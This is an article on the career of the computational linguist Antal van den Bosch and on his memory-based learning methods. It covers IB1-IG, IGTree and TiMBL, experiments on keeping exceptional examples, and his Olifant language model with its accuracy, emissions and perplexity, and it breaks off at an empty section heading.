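# Antal van den Bosch: career and work, from memory-based learning in Tilburg to Utrecht University

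## Education, appointments and honours

Antal van den Bosch (born 1969) is a Dutch computational linguist and professor of Language, Communication and Computation at Utrecht University. Computational linguists study language with computer models and build programs that process it. Most of his research combines this field with machine learning, in which programs learn patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. With the linguist Walter Daelemans he developed memory-based learning, a method in which a program stores its training examples and handles each new case by comparing it with the most similar ones.

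Van den Bosch's career is of interest today because of his work on language models, programs that predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Today's chatbots run on very large language models built from neural networks. He was predicting words from stored text long before chatbots did so at scale, and in October 2025 he and his colleagues presented Olifant, a language model that uses memory-based learning. He has also spent much of the past decade in administration, first as head of a national research institute and then on the board of the main public funder of Dutch research.

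### Training and first chairs

As a student of language arts at Tilburg University, Van den Bosch concentrated on computational linguistics. In 1997 Maastricht University awarded him a doctorate cum laude for research on models of the pronunciation of written words. The same letters can stand for different sounds, as "ough" does in "though", "tough" and "through", so a program has to use the neighbouring letters to determine the sound. Predicting a word from the words around it is a similar problem, with far more possible answers.

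Utrecht University's *Antal van den Bosch to be new chair Domain SSH* describes him as a trained theoretical linguist, psycholinguist (someone who studies how people process language) and computer scientist. After his doctorate he returned to Tilburg as a postdoctoral researcher and then a lecturer, and in 2008 he became Professor of Memory, Language and Meaning there.

In 2011 he moved to Radboud University in Nijmegen. Sources differ on the title of his chair there. Some biographies give it as Example-based Language Modelling, which closely describes his own method. The Meertens Institute called him Professor of Language and Speech Technology, a much broader title, when it announced him as its next director. *Antal van den Bosch*, a profile on the website of the Dutch research infrastructure CLARIAH, uses the same title. The university may have renamed the chair between 2011 and the end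 of 2016, but none of the announcements of his later posts mentions a change, and the two titles could equally be a formal and an informal name for one position.

At Nijmegen he also became research director of the Centre for Language Studies, the institute in the Faculty of Arts to which his chair belonged. By the time of the Meertens announcement he was a fellow of the Donders Institute for Brain, Cognition and Behavior, also at Radboud University, had ties with the Netherlands eScience Center, and was a guest professor at the Computational Linguistics & Psycholinguistics Research Center of the University of Antwerp. Antwerp is Daelemans's university, so the guest professorship kept a formal link between the two collaborators after Van den Bosch left Tilburg.

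### The Meertens Institute

On 1 January 2017 Van den Bosch became director of the Meertens Institute in Amsterdam, a research institute of the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences (KNAW). He succeeded Hans Bennis, who had led it since 1998 and was retiring.

The Meertens Institute studies and documents Dutch language and culture, mainly in everyday life. When Van den Bosch took over, its research covered oral culture, traditions and rituals, and language variation in sentence structure and sound. Researchers and the general public can consult its results and collections in online databases. KNAW's *Inger Leemans appointed interim director of Meertens Institute* (2022) describes these collections as a key component of the country's research infrastructure for the humanities. The director is therefore responsible for both a research programme and a national archive that scholars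 elsewhere depend on.

The Meertens Institute also works with the other institutes in the KNAW's Humanities Cluster, which have a joint committee of directors. From 2019 it and the Huygens Institute, another member of the cluster, ran NL-Lab, a joint group that investigates how people form, feel and pass on a national identity.

Van den Bosch's background in computational linguistics suited the institute, even though it was known for dialects and folk customs. Bennis had already used his seats on the boards of several digital projects to make it a centre of expertise in large-scale infrastructure for text and language research, and Van den Bosch sat on the board of one of those projects.

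He kept his Nijmegen professorship when he took the directorship. Later he was extraordinary professor of Language and Artificial Intelligence at the University of Amsterdam. "Extraordinary" translates the Dutch *bijzonder hoogleraar*, the holder of a special chair, usually part-time, that an outside body pays for. It is common in the Netherlands to work at both a national research institute and a university. More than 180 professors do so across the country's 22 national institutes, according to NWO-I (2026), the foundation that runs the other large group of these institutes.

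It is unclear when Van den Bosch's Amsterdam post replaced his Nijmegen one. His CLARIAH profile gives the Amsterdam title in the heading and the Nijmegen title in the text below, evidently because someone updated only the heading. The end of the Amsterdam post is better documented. *Antal van den Bosch appointed Professor of Language, Communication and Computation* (2022), a notice from Utrecht's linguistics institute, UiL OTS, lists him as both extraordinary professor in Amsterdam and Meertens director until 1 September 2022. The cultural historian Inger Leemans became interim director of the Meertens on 1 October, for six months. That leaves September 2022 unaccounted for, and the KNAW said only that he had been director "from 2017".

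### CLARIAH and CLARIN

The directorship gave him a leading part in building shared digital tools for the humanities. CLARIAH, the Common Lab Research Infrastructure for the Arts and Humanities, is a Dutch project that links digital sources and data from separate collections and makes them available to scholars. Van den Bosch was already on its board when he joined the Meertens Institute, and he led the project as principal investigator from September 2020 to June 2022.

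CLARIAH had grown out of several earlier projects, so it served linguists, media researchers, and social and economic historians separately. On handing over, Van den Bosch told CLARIAH (2022) that the aim in his period had been to unite these groups and develop common resources for all the humanities. "I am proud we pulled this off," he said, and he gave much of the credit to the linguist Jan Odijk, who had started the project and played a major part in its predecessors.

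His successor, Dirk van Miert of the Huygens Institute, was more sober about how much scholars were using the result. He said in the same announcement that too many of them had no idea what CLARIAH could do for them, and that the next year and a half would go into informing and teaching them. This is compatible with Van den Bosch's remark, which was about the unified infrastructure itself. A project team can build that on its own, but its use depends on thousands of historians and literary scholars changing how they work.

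CLARIN is the European research infrastructure for language data and language-processing tools. Several countries run it together as a European Research Infrastructure Consortium (ERIC), a legal form under European Union law. Van den Bosch replaced Andreas Witt on its board of directors on 1 March 2022. His particular task, according to CLARIAH's *Antal van den Bosch joins the CLARIN ERIC Board of Directors* (2022), was to strengthen CLARIN's ties with the wider AI world. He argued that much of CLARIN's work is natural language processing and so already belongs to AI. He also argued that AI developers in companies and universities were "eagerly looking for existing tools and resources", and that CLARIN should count them among its users.

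He was still on that board after he moved to Utrecht, since his profile at the Centre for Digital Humanities there lists the seat alongside his Utrecht chair. It is uncertain whether he has since left the board, or when.

### Utrecht

Van den Bosch became Professor of Language, Communication and Computation at Utrecht University on 1 September 2022. He is a faculty professor in the Faculty of Humanities, based in the Department of Languages, Literature and Communication. Through the appointment, the faculty wanted to connect its research with university-wide programmes on data science and on the government of digital society.

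In June 2022 he gave UiL OTS two reasons for coming: computer models of language were increasingly in line with fundamental research, for example on language variation and literacy, and society had a growing need for good tools to help people write, speak and read. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November, three months after he had taken up the chair, and the need for such tools soon became obvious.

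By the following spring he was also strategic advisor to Utrecht's Centre for Digital Humanities. The centre's profile lists him as an Amazon Scholar too, but gives no dates. Amazon gives that title to academics who work on the company's research problems, usually part-time, while keeping their university posts. All his other positions have been at public institutions.

### The Dutch Research Council

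On 1 July 2023, ten months after arriving in Utrecht, he became chair of the Social Sciences and Humanities domain of the Dutch Research Council (NWO) and a member of its Executive Board, according to the Centre for Digital Humanities' *Antal van den Bosch new chair Domain SSH* (2023). He succeeded Hans de Bruijn, who had been acting chair for a few months. "The combination of science and governance attracts me," Van den Bosch told Utrecht University, and he named unimpeded collaboration as his favourite of the ambitions in the council's strategy.

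NWO is a public body under the Ministry of Education, Culture and Science. Its four domains award research grants in the natural sciences, the social sciences and humanities, the applied and engineering sciences, and medicine. Its institutes carry out research under a separate foundation, NWO-I. Domain chairs are involved in both the grants and the institutes because they sit on the Executive Board, whose six members also form the NWO-I board.

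The second role is on the board of NWO-I, which had ten institutes and 1,883 employees at the end of 2025. The institutes work in fields as different as subatomic physics, oceanography and space research, and one, a centre for the study of crime and law enforcement, is in the social sciences. The board sets each institute's mission and scientific strategy and oversees matters such as research integrity and knowledge security. In the summer of 2025, NWO-I and the KNAW published a joint vision for their 22 institutes. By then, Van den Bosch had been both director of a KNAW institute and a member of the board responsible for the NWO institutes.

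### His present position

His Utrecht professorship is certain, but his administrative posts in 2026 are less clear. In June 2026, his Utrecht University staff page, *Prof. dr. Antal van den Bosch*, listed him as Vice Dean on the Faculty Board. Other biographies still listed the NWO post and did not mention the vice-deanship.

Utrecht University did not yet list the vice-deanship on the same staff page in March 2026, which suggests that Van den Bosch took it up that spring. This is weak evidence, because staff pages often lag behind events. The University of Amsterdam's *Sven Dupré appointed dean of Faculty of Humanities* (2025) reports that Dupré, a vice-dean at Utrecht, was due to leave on 1 May 2026 to lead the humanities faculty in Amsterdam. Van den Bosch may have filled his place, but this is a guess from the dates.

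Van den Bosch's first term on the NWO board would have run to the end of June 2026, since members other than the president and vice president serve three-year terms, renewable once. He was certainly on the board on 31 December 2025. He was very probably still there some months later, because the NWO-I website then listed him beside Ena Voûte, who had taken over the applied sciences domain after the start of 2026. In 2025 NWO prepared to fill two board seats, the chairs for the natural sciences and for the applied sciences, but did not look for a successor to Van den Bosch. In August 2026 FEPS's *Antal VAN DEN BOSCH*, a biography on the website of a European think tank, still listed the NWO post as current, though the page may have been out of date.

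There is no public notice of a second term, his departure or a successor. Given the dates, he may have returned to faculty administration as his first term ended, with a short overlap, or he may hold both posts.

### Honours

Van den Bosch became a member of the KNAW in 2012, the year after he moved to Nijmegen and well before he ran one of its institutes. Membership is a scholarly distinction, separate from the job of director, and is among the highest forms of recognition by colleagues for a scientist working in the Netherlands. Expert juries in each field now select the new members, 16 of them in 2026. According to the University of Amsterdam's *Four UvA professors appointed members of KNAW* (2026), those chosen excel in research and also attach importance to a role in society.

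In February 2023 he joined the Royal Holland Society of Sciences and Humanities, the oldest learned society in the Netherlands, founded in 1752. It has about 550 scientists as members. According to myScience's *Six Utrecht Professors join the RHSSH*, they are responsible for organising activities that bring science closer to citizens.

He is also a fellow of the European Association for Artificial Intelligence, a federation of national AI societies that awards the title for contributions to the field in Europe. FEPS lists the fellowship without a year. It is the only one of his three honours from an AI organisation, although his university chairs have been in language.

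## How memory-based learning works

Van den Bosch developed memory-based learning with Walter Daelemans. Daelemans had trained in an older tradition of AI, in which programmers wrote knowledge into programs by hand. At the AI laboratory of the University of Brussels, he turned to programs that learn from examples. According to his page at CLiPS, his research centre in Antwerp, one of the main influences on him was the work of Craig Stanfill and David Waltz, who had described a similar method, "memory-based reasoning", in 1986.

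Daelemans became a lecturer in Tilburg in 1989, and in 1992 he and Van den Bosch introduced IB1-IG, the basic form of their method, in a comparison with neural networks on a hyphenation task. Daelemans meant to write a book about the approach during a fellowship at the Netherlands Institute for Advanced Study (NIAS) in 1995–96. NWO then invited him to propose a large research programme, and he spent most of the fellowship on the proposal, he wrote in *Daelemans, W.M.P*, NIAS's short account of his stay.

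A large NWO grant paid for the research group ILK (Induction of Linguistic Knowledge) at Tilburg, which Daelemans dates to 1997 in his CV. Van den Bosch, who finished his doctorate that year, worked in the group. Daelemans has been a full-time professor in Antwerp since 1999 but kept a part-time post in Tilburg until 2006, according to CLiPS. Cambridge University Press published Daelemans and Van den Bosch's book, *Memory-Based Language Processing*, in September 2005, ten years after the fellowship.

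In the handbook chapter *Memory-Based Learning*, Daelemans and Van den Bosch (2009) argue that people and programs can go beyond the examples they know by comparing new cases with stored ones, without rules or other abstractions. The majority view in linguistics since Noam Chomsky has been that such abstractions are necessary. Computer scientists call the memory-based approach lazy learning, because the program does almost nothing with its examples until it has a new case to handle. Eager learners, such as decision trees and neural networks, turn the examples into an abstract model during training and then discard the examples.

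### From text to instances

To use the method, a programmer first turns a language task into a series of choices from a fixed list of answers. For pronunciation, this means one choice per letter. The program slides a window over the word so that each letter in turn is in the middle, with up to three letters on either side. The word "booking" yields seven instances. The features of each instance are the letters in the window, and its class is the sound of the middle letter. The k has b-o-o before it and i-n-g after it, and its class is the k-sound. When two letters share one sound, as the two o's do here, one of them gets an empty class.

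The window can move over words as well as letters. Daelemans and Van den Bosch describe its use in hyphenation, dividing sentences into phrases, and translation. Other tasks suit a different kind of instance. In spam filtering, for example, the features can be the words of a whole message, regardless of their order. In every case, training consists of storing the instances and computing a few statistics about the features. A new example can go into the memory at any time without lengthy retraining.

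### Distance and weights

The simplest way to compare two instances is to count the features on which they differ. But some features are more useful than others. The sound of a letter depends mainly on the letter itself, and much less on a letter three places away. IB1-IG therefore gives each feature *i* a weight *w*, and defines the distance between a new instance *X* and a stored instance *Y* as

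$$\Delta(X,Y)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\delta(x_i,y_i)$$

Here *n* is the number of features, and δ is 0 if the two instances have the same value for a feature and 1 otherwise. This measure, called the overlap distance, treats all mismatches on a feature alike, so b is as far from p as from a.

The weight is the feature's gain ratio:

$$w_i=\frac{H(C)-\sum_{v}P(v)\,H(C|v)}{-\sum_{v}P(v)\log_2 P(v)}$$

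*H(C)* is the entropy of the class, which measures uncertainty about the right answer. It equals −Σ *P(c)* log₂ *P(c)* over all classes *c*, so two equally likely answers give one bit. The numerator is the average drop in this uncertainty once the feature's value *v* is known. The probabilities are proportions in the training examples.

The denominator is the entropy of the feature itself. In *TiMBL*, a guide to the group's software, Daelemans, Zavrel and colleagues (2003) explain why it is needed, using hospital records in which every patient has a unique number. The patient number removes all uncertainty about the records in the set, but is useless for a new patient. Dividing by this entropy lowers the weight of such features, although the gain ratio is still somewhat biased towards features with many values.

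Finally, the program finds the stored examples closest to the new case and gives it their class. The number *k*, usually 1, sets how many of the shortest distances the program considers. If several examples are equally close, the program chooses the most common class among them.

### A worked example

Suppose a program has to pronounce the letter c and can see only one letter on either side. It starts with the first four words in this table, and "cello" comes later.

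| Word | Letter before c | Letter after c | Sound of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| face | a | e | s |
| decide | e | i | s |
| vacate | a | a | k |
| decoy | e | o | k |
| cello | start of word | e | ch |

Half the c's in the four words have an s-sound and half have a k-sound, so the uncertainty is one bit. Whether the letter before c is a or e, one word with each sound remains, so the left letter removes no uncertainty and has weight 0. The right letter always determines the sound, a gain of one bit. But like the patient number, it has a different value in each case, so its entropy is two bits and its weight is one bit divided by two, or 0.5.

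Adding "cello" raises the uncertainty about the sound to 1.52 bits. The left letter becomes informative, because the start of a word now indicates the ch-sound. Dividing its gain of 0.72 bits by its own entropy of 1.52 bits gives a weight of about 0.47. The right letter has a gain of 1.12 bits and an entropy of 1.92 bits, so its weight is about 0.58.

In the new word "pacify", the c has an "a" before it and an "i" after it. "Decide" differs only in the letter before the c, which puts it at a distance of 0.47. "Face" and "vacate" differ only in the letter after the c, at a distance of 0.58, and the other two words differ in both letters. "Decide" is the nearest, so the program correctly assigns the s-sound.

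"Cellist" matches "cello" exactly, and the program pronounces it correctly with a ch-sound. If someone had deleted "cello" as an oddity, the weights would return to 0 and 0.5, "face" would be the nearest word, and "cellist" would begin with an s-sound.

However, the narrow window also causes errors. "Cent" has its c at the start of the word and before an e, as "cello" does, so the program now gives it a ch-sound, although it would have pronounced "cent" correctly before it stored "cello". Adding "centre" and "cedar" to memory would correct "cent" but make "cellist" wrong, because most of the stored words that begin with "ce" would then have an s-sound. With those words in memory, a window of three letters on either side would get both right, since "cent" would match "centre" and "cellist" would match "cello", but it still could not separate "cellist" from "cell".

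### IGTree and TiMBL

At worst, IB1-IG has to compare each new case with every example in memory. *IGTree* (Daelemans, Van den Bosch and Weijters, 1997) presented a faster variant that compresses the examples into a decision tree. The program ranks the features by weight and makes a branch for each value of the most important one. It then splits each branch by the next feature, and stops splitting a branch once all its examples have the same class.

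For the five words above, the tree splits first on the letter after c. The branches for i, a and o end there, because only one sound is left on each. Under e, both the s-sound and the ch-sound remain, so the tree splits again on the letter before c. The tree saves space by not storing the letter before c for "decide", "vacate" or "decoy".

At each split, the tree also stores the most common class of the examples below it. To classify a new word, the program follows one path down from the top. If it finds no matching branch, it stops and gives the most common class at that point. For example, given a word with a c before t, the program would stop at the top of this tree, and the letter before c would not affect the answer.

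In *MBT*, Daelemans, Zavrel and colleagues (1996) had already tried using IGTree to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. It was as accurate as IB1-IG, at 96.0%, but took 29 seconds instead of about 50 minutes and needed 35 kilobytes of memory instead of 977. In *Memory-based Language Models*, Van den Bosch, Risco Patón and colleagues (2025) report similar space savings in much larger systems, with compression of about 95%. IGTree works less well when several features are about equally important, because a small change in the weights then produces a completely different tree. A later hybrid, TRIBL2, starts as a tree search and switches to nearest-neighbour search at the first mismatch.

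Researchers elsewhere could use these methods through TiMBL, the Tilburg Memory-Based Learner, which the group first released in 1998. Ko van der Sloot did most of the programming. The code began as a rewrite of a program by Peter Berck, which was based on Daelemans's original version of IB1-IG. Users supplied a file of examples and chose the algorithm, the weights and *k*. In the 2003 guide's tutorial, TiMBL chooses among the five Dutch diminutive endings and gets 920 of 950 test words right. It can also print the stored examples behind each decision, so a user can see which words led to a mistake.

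TiMBL's 2003 licence allowed only educational and non-commercial research use and required users to register. The software has since become open source. In February 2026, CLARIAH's *TiMBL* listed it as still in active development, with versions for C++ and Python programmers.

### Testing the value of exceptions

The main evidence for keeping words like "cello" comes from *Forgetting Exceptions is Harmful in Language Learning*, a 1998 preprint by Daelemans, Van den Bosch and Zavrel. Most machine-learning researchers at the time instead expected a program to do better on new cases if it dropped rare and odd examples, since many of these are errors in the data.

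The experiments covered four tasks in English. In the pronunciation task, the program had to give the sound and stress for each letter of 77,565 words, a total of 675,745 instances. In the word-class task, it labelled about a million words of running text, where the same word can belong to different classes, as in "they can can a can". In the prepositional-phrase task, it had to decide whether a phrase belonged to the verb, as in "he eats pizza with a fork", or to the noun, as in "he eats pizza with anchovies". It received only the four main words of each example. The last task was to mark simple noun phrases in newspaper text.

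Daelemans and his co-authors first removed between 1% and 50% of the training examples from IB1-IG's memory, in eight steps, and tested what was left on new cases. They chose the examples by two measures. Typicality is an example's average similarity to its own class divided by its average similarity to all other classes. Class prediction strength is how often an example, when it is another's nearest neighbour, has the same class. They removed the lowest-scoring examples in some runs and the highest-scoring in others. The least typical examples in the pronunciation data included pieces of "Czech" and "Freudian", whose foreign spellings make them exceptions much like "cello".

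Removing examples never improved accuracy. In the pronunciation task, removing even 1% of the examples lowered accuracy significantly, however the researchers chose them. In the word-class task, removing 1% lowered accuracy if the examples were exceptional, but the researchers could remove up to 10% of the most typical ones without a significant loss. In the noun-phrase task, they could remove up to 30% of the examples with the lowest class prediction strength without a significant loss, but removing just 1% by typicality lowered accuracy.

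They then compared IB1-IG, its memory intact, with IGTree and C5.0, a commercial decision-tree program that removes branches which seem to rest on too few examples. This time they used tenfold cross-validation. They divided the data into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

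| Task | IB1-IG | IGTree | C5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronunciation | 93.45 | 93.09 | 92.48 |
| Word classes | 97.94 | 97.75 | 97.97 |
| Prepositional phrases | 83.48 | 78.28 | 80.89 |
| Noun phrases | 98.07 | 97.28 | did not finish |

IB1-IG beat IGTree on all four tasks. It also beat C5.0 on two of the three tasks that C5.0 could finish; C5.0 ran out of memory on the noun phrases. C5.0 did better on word classes, but only by about 30 words in 100,000. All these differences are statistically significant, but most are small. The large ones are in the prepositional-phrase task, where even expert annotators who saw only the four words agreed with the official answer 88.2% of the time.

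### Why exceptions help

Daelemans and colleagues explain the results by arguing that exceptions in language tend to come in small families, such as "cello" and "cellist", so a stored member of a family helps with the next member that turns up. About 60% of the pronunciation examples had no more than five neighbours of their own class closer than the nearest neighbour of a different class. The researchers also found that, among the stored examples IB1-IG used, even atypical ones supported correct answers more often than errors. They cautioned that this does not prove that removing those examples causes the damage.

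Their extra runs with C5.0 help separate the effect of forgetting from the effect of the tree structure. With its cutting switched off, C5.0's score on pronunciation rose from 92.48% to 93.34%, which closes most of the gap with IB1-IG, so forgetting was the main problem on this task. On prepositional phrases the same change made no significant difference, and the problem seems to be the tree itself. Once a tree has followed a branch, it can no longer reach examples that differ on that feature, even if they are closer overall. On every task, when IGTree was wrong and IB1-IG was right, memory usually held a closer example that IGTree could not use.

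Other researchers had seen similar effects with statistical methods, which makes it less likely that the result is peculiar to one algorithm. Daelemans and colleagues cite Michael Collins and James Brooks, whose accuracy on prepositional phrases fell from 84.1% to 81.6% when they ignored all events that occurred fewer than five times.

### Limits of the evidence

However, a program does not need every example. In *Implicit Schemata and Categories in Memory-based Language Processing*, Van den Bosch and Daelemans (2013) report that they could randomly delete 80% of the prepositional-phrase examples, and 90% of those for Dutch diminutives, without significant harm. This is compatible with the family explanation, because random deletion usually leaves a few members of a family, whereas a measure that picks out exceptions can remove the whole family at once. But the slogan about forgetting is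 too broad, since the harm seems to depend on which examples are deleted.

In the word-class data, the least typical examples were largely annotation errors, yet removing them lowered the score. The test cases came from the same corpus and may well have contained the same errors, in which case a program that had stored an error would be marked correct for repeating it. Some of the benefit of keeping every example in memory on this task may therefore be an artefact of the test.

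Sandra Kübler raised a more general objection in her 2006 review of the book *Memory-Based Language Processing*. The book compares memory-based learning with a program that learns rules, and again concludes that deleting examples does harm. Kübler found this "a little too straightforward" and cited a 2002 study by Daelemans himself and Véronique Hoste, which showed that the choice of settings and features often changes accuracy more than the choice of algorithm does. Her objection applies more to the differences of less than one percentage point in the 1998 table than to the removal experiments, in which the algorithm and its settings stayed the same.

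The 1998 preprint includes no tests on data from outside language, so it cannot show whether small families of exceptions are more common in language than elsewhere.

Slow classification was the main practical drawback. Both kinds of decision tree classified new cases roughly a hundred times faster than IB1-IG. The gap was far wider on noun phrases, where IB1-IG needed more than five hours for a test that IGTree finished in eight seconds. Daelemans and Van den Bosch therefore recommended a full memory only where accuracy matters more than speed or storage. Neural networks later displaced memory-based learning in mainstream language technology.

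## Predicting the next word from stored examples

By the mid-2000s Van den Bosch was using memory-based learning to predict words, a task with tens of thousands of possible answers. In *Scalable classification-based word prediction and confusible correction* (2005, though his later papers date it to 2006), he treated every word as a class and the words around it as features. The task is attractive partly because any digital text supplies training examples without hand labelling.

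Even-Zohar and Roth (2000) had already treated word prediction as classification in *A Classification Approach to Word Prediction*, using linguistic information about the context as well as the words themselves. Van den Bosch used only words and concentrated on scale. He trained IGTree, the fast tree version of his method, on up to 30 million words of Reuters news, with seven words on either side of each missing word. It filled in 42.2% of the words correctly in other Reuters news, but only 12.6% in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Each tenfold increase in training data added about 8 percentage points on news and about 2 on the novel.

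The program scored 42.2% using the words on both sides of the gap, so this figure does not measure next-word prediction. With 10 million examples, it scored 28.0% on news using only the preceding words and 36.9% using both sides.

In a shorter account of the same experiments, *All-word prediction as the ultimate confusable disambiguation* (2006), Van den Bosch pointed out that IGTree is functionally equivalent to the n-gram model with back-off, a well-known kind of language model. Such a model counts which words follow each short sequence of words. If the full sequence did not occur in the training data, the model falls back on a shorter one, much as IGTree stops at the last matching branch. IGTree had the advantage of handling much longer sequences with reasonable computing resources.

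### Spelling correction and text completion

The first practical use was spelling correction. Many mistakes are real words, so a dictionary does not catch them. In "fighting for more then nine years", the program ignores "then" and looks for the stored context that best fits the surrounding words. It finds "operation for more than 15 years" and suggests "than". A version that Van den Bosch trained only on "than" and "then" chose correctly 97.2% of the time. The general word predictor, which chose from the whole vocabulary, produced the right one of the two in 59.4% of cases.

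The word predictor became WOPR, a program dating from 2006 to 2011. Van den Bosch worked with Peter Berck on memory-based language modelling, and in 2012 and 2013 they applied it to grammatical errors such as wrong prepositions. Berck then wrote a doctoral thesis on text correction at Radboud University. Wessel Stoop contributed to WOPR and to two related online spelling checkers, Valkuil.net and Fowlt.net.

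Text completion was the other main use. In *Effects of Context and Recency in Scaled Word Completion* (2011), Van den Bosch studied how the preceding words and recently used words can help a program finish the word someone is typing. With Soothsayer, Stoop and Van den Bosch (2014) adapted the predictions to the individual user's language, partly to help people who communicate through a device. In both correction and completion, the user accepts or rejects each suggestion, so a program that is often wrong can still save time.

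### How Olifant makes a prediction

At Utrecht, Van den Bosch returned to WOPR and turned it into Olifant, named after the Dutch word for elephant. He presented it in an October 2025 preprint with Ainhoa Risco Patón and Teun Buijse of Utrecht University, Berck (by then at Lund University), and Maarten van Gompel of the KNAW. Risco Patón also wrote a master's thesis on the subject. Van den Bosch gave a public lecture and demonstration in February 2026, and the University of Groningen's announcement of it, *Lecture + demo* (2026), describes Olifant as a revived 20-year-old idea.

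Olifant predicts each token from the four before it, using them as features. The nearest token is always the most informative by gain ratio, so the first level of the storage tree holds the token just before the one being predicted, the second level holds the token before that, and so on. Each node in the tree also records how often each token came next in the training text, and Olifant predicts the most frequent one. To generate text, the program adds this token to the end, moves the window forward by one token and repeats the search.

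Olifant can search the tree with IB1-IG, IGTree or the hybrid TRIBL2. IGTree stops at the first token without a matching branch. At that point, TRIBL2 instead takes all the examples below the last match and compares them with the new case on the remaining tokens, so a match further back can still affect the answer.

Van den Bosch and colleagues trace one prediction, for the token after "membrane was synthesized". The program splits the last word into "synthes" and "ized", so its four tokens of context cover only three words. TRIBL2 found stored examples with "synthes" and "ized" in the right places, but none had "was" before "synthes". It then compared these examples on the remaining token, but none had "membrane" in the right place either, which left 20 examples at the same distance. The model predicted "by", their most common next token. The text actually continued with "through", which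 did not come next in any of the 20.

The 20 examples show why the model made the mistake. It had no stored case of "through" in a close enough context, and the word "membrane" had no influence. "By" would also have been good English, but the test accepts only the word that the author used. IGTree allows much less inspection because it has discarded most of the tree. It can show only the counts and how far down the search went.

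### Accuracy

The team trained Olifant on up to about five billion tokens from EduFineWeb, a collection of educational web pages, and tested it on 512,660 other tokens from the same collection. For comparison they ran two families of neural language models, OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 and EleutherAI's GPT-Neo from 2021. For TRIBL2, the line that best fits all the results is

$$\text{accuracy}=-0.1006+0.0178\,\ln N$$

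where *N* is the number of training tokens. This gives about 23% correct at 100 million tokens, and an extra 4.1 percentage points for each tenfold increase. From one billion tokens upward, the results fit a steeper line:

$$\text{accuracy}=-0.3960+0.0316\,\ln N$$

Here a tenfold increase in tokens adds 7.3 percentage points to accuracy, which reaches about 31% at five billion tokens. Extrapolated to a trillion tokens, accuracy would be 39% on the first line and 48% on the second.

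Van den Bosch and his co-authors suggest that, with enough data, four tokens of context might be enough to match or even surpass these older GPT models. This suggestion depends mostly on the steeper line, which is based on five measurements. They have no explanation for the bend. They are more cautious in their conclusions, writing that their best results "are only approaching those of GPT-2".

Even this comparison probably favours Olifant somewhat, because its training and test texts came from the same collection, whereas GPT-2 had learned from a different set of web pages. In the 2006 experiments, accuracy fell by more than two thirds when the test text changed from news to a novel. The effect should be smaller for a varied collection of web pages, but measuring it would require a test on other text. The team also did not compare Olifant with a conventional n-gram model. This is a serious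 gap, because without that comparison it is unclear how much TRIBL2 adds to the older technique.

The short context is the main obstacle to higher accuracy. With one token of context, TRIBL2 levelled off at about 16%. Three, four and five tokens gave almost the same results, and the team found only small gains with up to 16 tokens. Long sequences rarely recur word for word, so most of the extra positions go unmatched. GPT-2 can use 1,024 tokens, and its attention mechanism can pick out a relevant word anywhere in that context. On the project page, *WOPR*, the developers name the lack of such a mechanism as a weakness and describe attention as "arguably the killer feature" of the neural models.

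The Olifant team propose two remedies. The first is to add the wider context as an unordered collection of words, so that a word's exact position no longer matters. The second is to use a distance measure that treats words with similar uses as partly alike, instead of counting every mismatch equally.

### Speed, emissions and memory

Olifant's clearest advantage is that it takes few resources to run. With 100 million training tokens, TRIBL2 predicted 118 tokens a second and IGTree 739, at roughly the same accuracy. IB1-IG needed nearly a second for each token. In the master's thesis *Eco-friendly LLMs* (2025), Risco Patón compared IGTree with neural models and found the neural models more accurate but much slower and more resource-intensive. IGTree predicted 9% to 18% of tokens correctly.

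The team estimated emissions from the electricity that each model used. The two Olifant models in this table had 500 million training tokens.

| Model | Estimated CO2 per predicted token (mg) |
|---|---|
| IGTree | 0.026 |
| TRIBL2 | 0.128 |
| GPT-2 XL | 3.155 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 5.221 |

GPT-2 XL therefore emitted about 25 times as much as TRIBL2 and 120 times as much as IGTree. But the team ran the GPT models on ordinary processors (CPUs), and people usually run them on graphics processors (GPUs). When the team ran the smallest GPT-2 on a GPU, its electricity use fell to about a third. If the same holds for GPT-2 XL, the ratios would drop to about 8 and 40. TRIBL2 and IGTree would still emit much less per token, but their predictions are less accurate.

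The claim about training is weaker. Utrecht University's *Olifant*, another announcement of the February lecture, puts the saving in electricity at about a thousandfold. The preprint compares CO2 emissions instead. Its authors assume 140 grams per billion training tokens and calculate that Olifant would emit 49 kilograms for the 350 billion tokens used to train BLOOM, a neural model from 2022 whose training emitted an estimated 24.7 tonnes. The ratio is about 500, although they round it to three orders of magnitude. The ratio for electricity could be higher, since BLOOM's developers trained it in France, where generating electricity emits relatively little CO2.

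However, BLOOM is a very large network, with 176 billion parameters (the numbers that a neural network adjusts during training). In *Towards Green Text Generation*, Van den Bosch (2026) estimates that training TinyLlama, a much smaller network with 1.1 billion parameters, took roughly 10,000 to 100,000 times as much energy as training his largest model in the study. TinyLlama was also trained on about 2,750 times as much text, so it used only about 4 to 40 times as much energy per training token. Much of the thousandfold saving therefore comes from using BLOOM as the comparison.

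Nobody has trained Olifant on 350 billion tokens, and memory would be a problem. A TRIBL2 model trained on one billion tokens takes up about 53 gigabytes, and one trained on two billion takes up about 93. At the rate of the larger model, 350 billion tokens would need about 16 terabytes, twice the memory of the largest machines available to the team, although each added token takes less memory as the model grows. IGTree, which compresses its trees, would need far less.

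### The perplexity result

Olifant seems to do better than GPT-2 on one measure, perplexity, which expresses how uncertain a model is about the text it has to predict. The formula is

$$\text{perplexity}=2^{-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 p_i}$$

where *N* is now the number of test tokens and *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 10 means that the model was as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens.

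TRIBL2 and IB1-IG had much lower perplexities than the GPT models, but only because the team left out every token to which a model had given zero probability. Including even one would have made the perplexity infinite. GPT-2 gives every token in its vocabulary some probability, so none were left out of its score. TRIBL2 typically considers only about six candidates, and it gave the correct token zero probability 58% of the time with 100 million training tokens and 37% of the time with 5.5 billion. Its score therefore covers only the cases in which the correct token was among its candidates, so the perplexities don't show which model predicts better. The team explain the omission but still present the low perplexities as a result of the comparison.

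In 2005 Van den Bosch declined to use ordinary perplexity for IGTree because, he wrote, the algorithm's answers often depended on a handful of examples and were "quite remote from a reliable probabilistic interpretation". The same objection applies to TRIBL2.

### Recitation, copyright and sources

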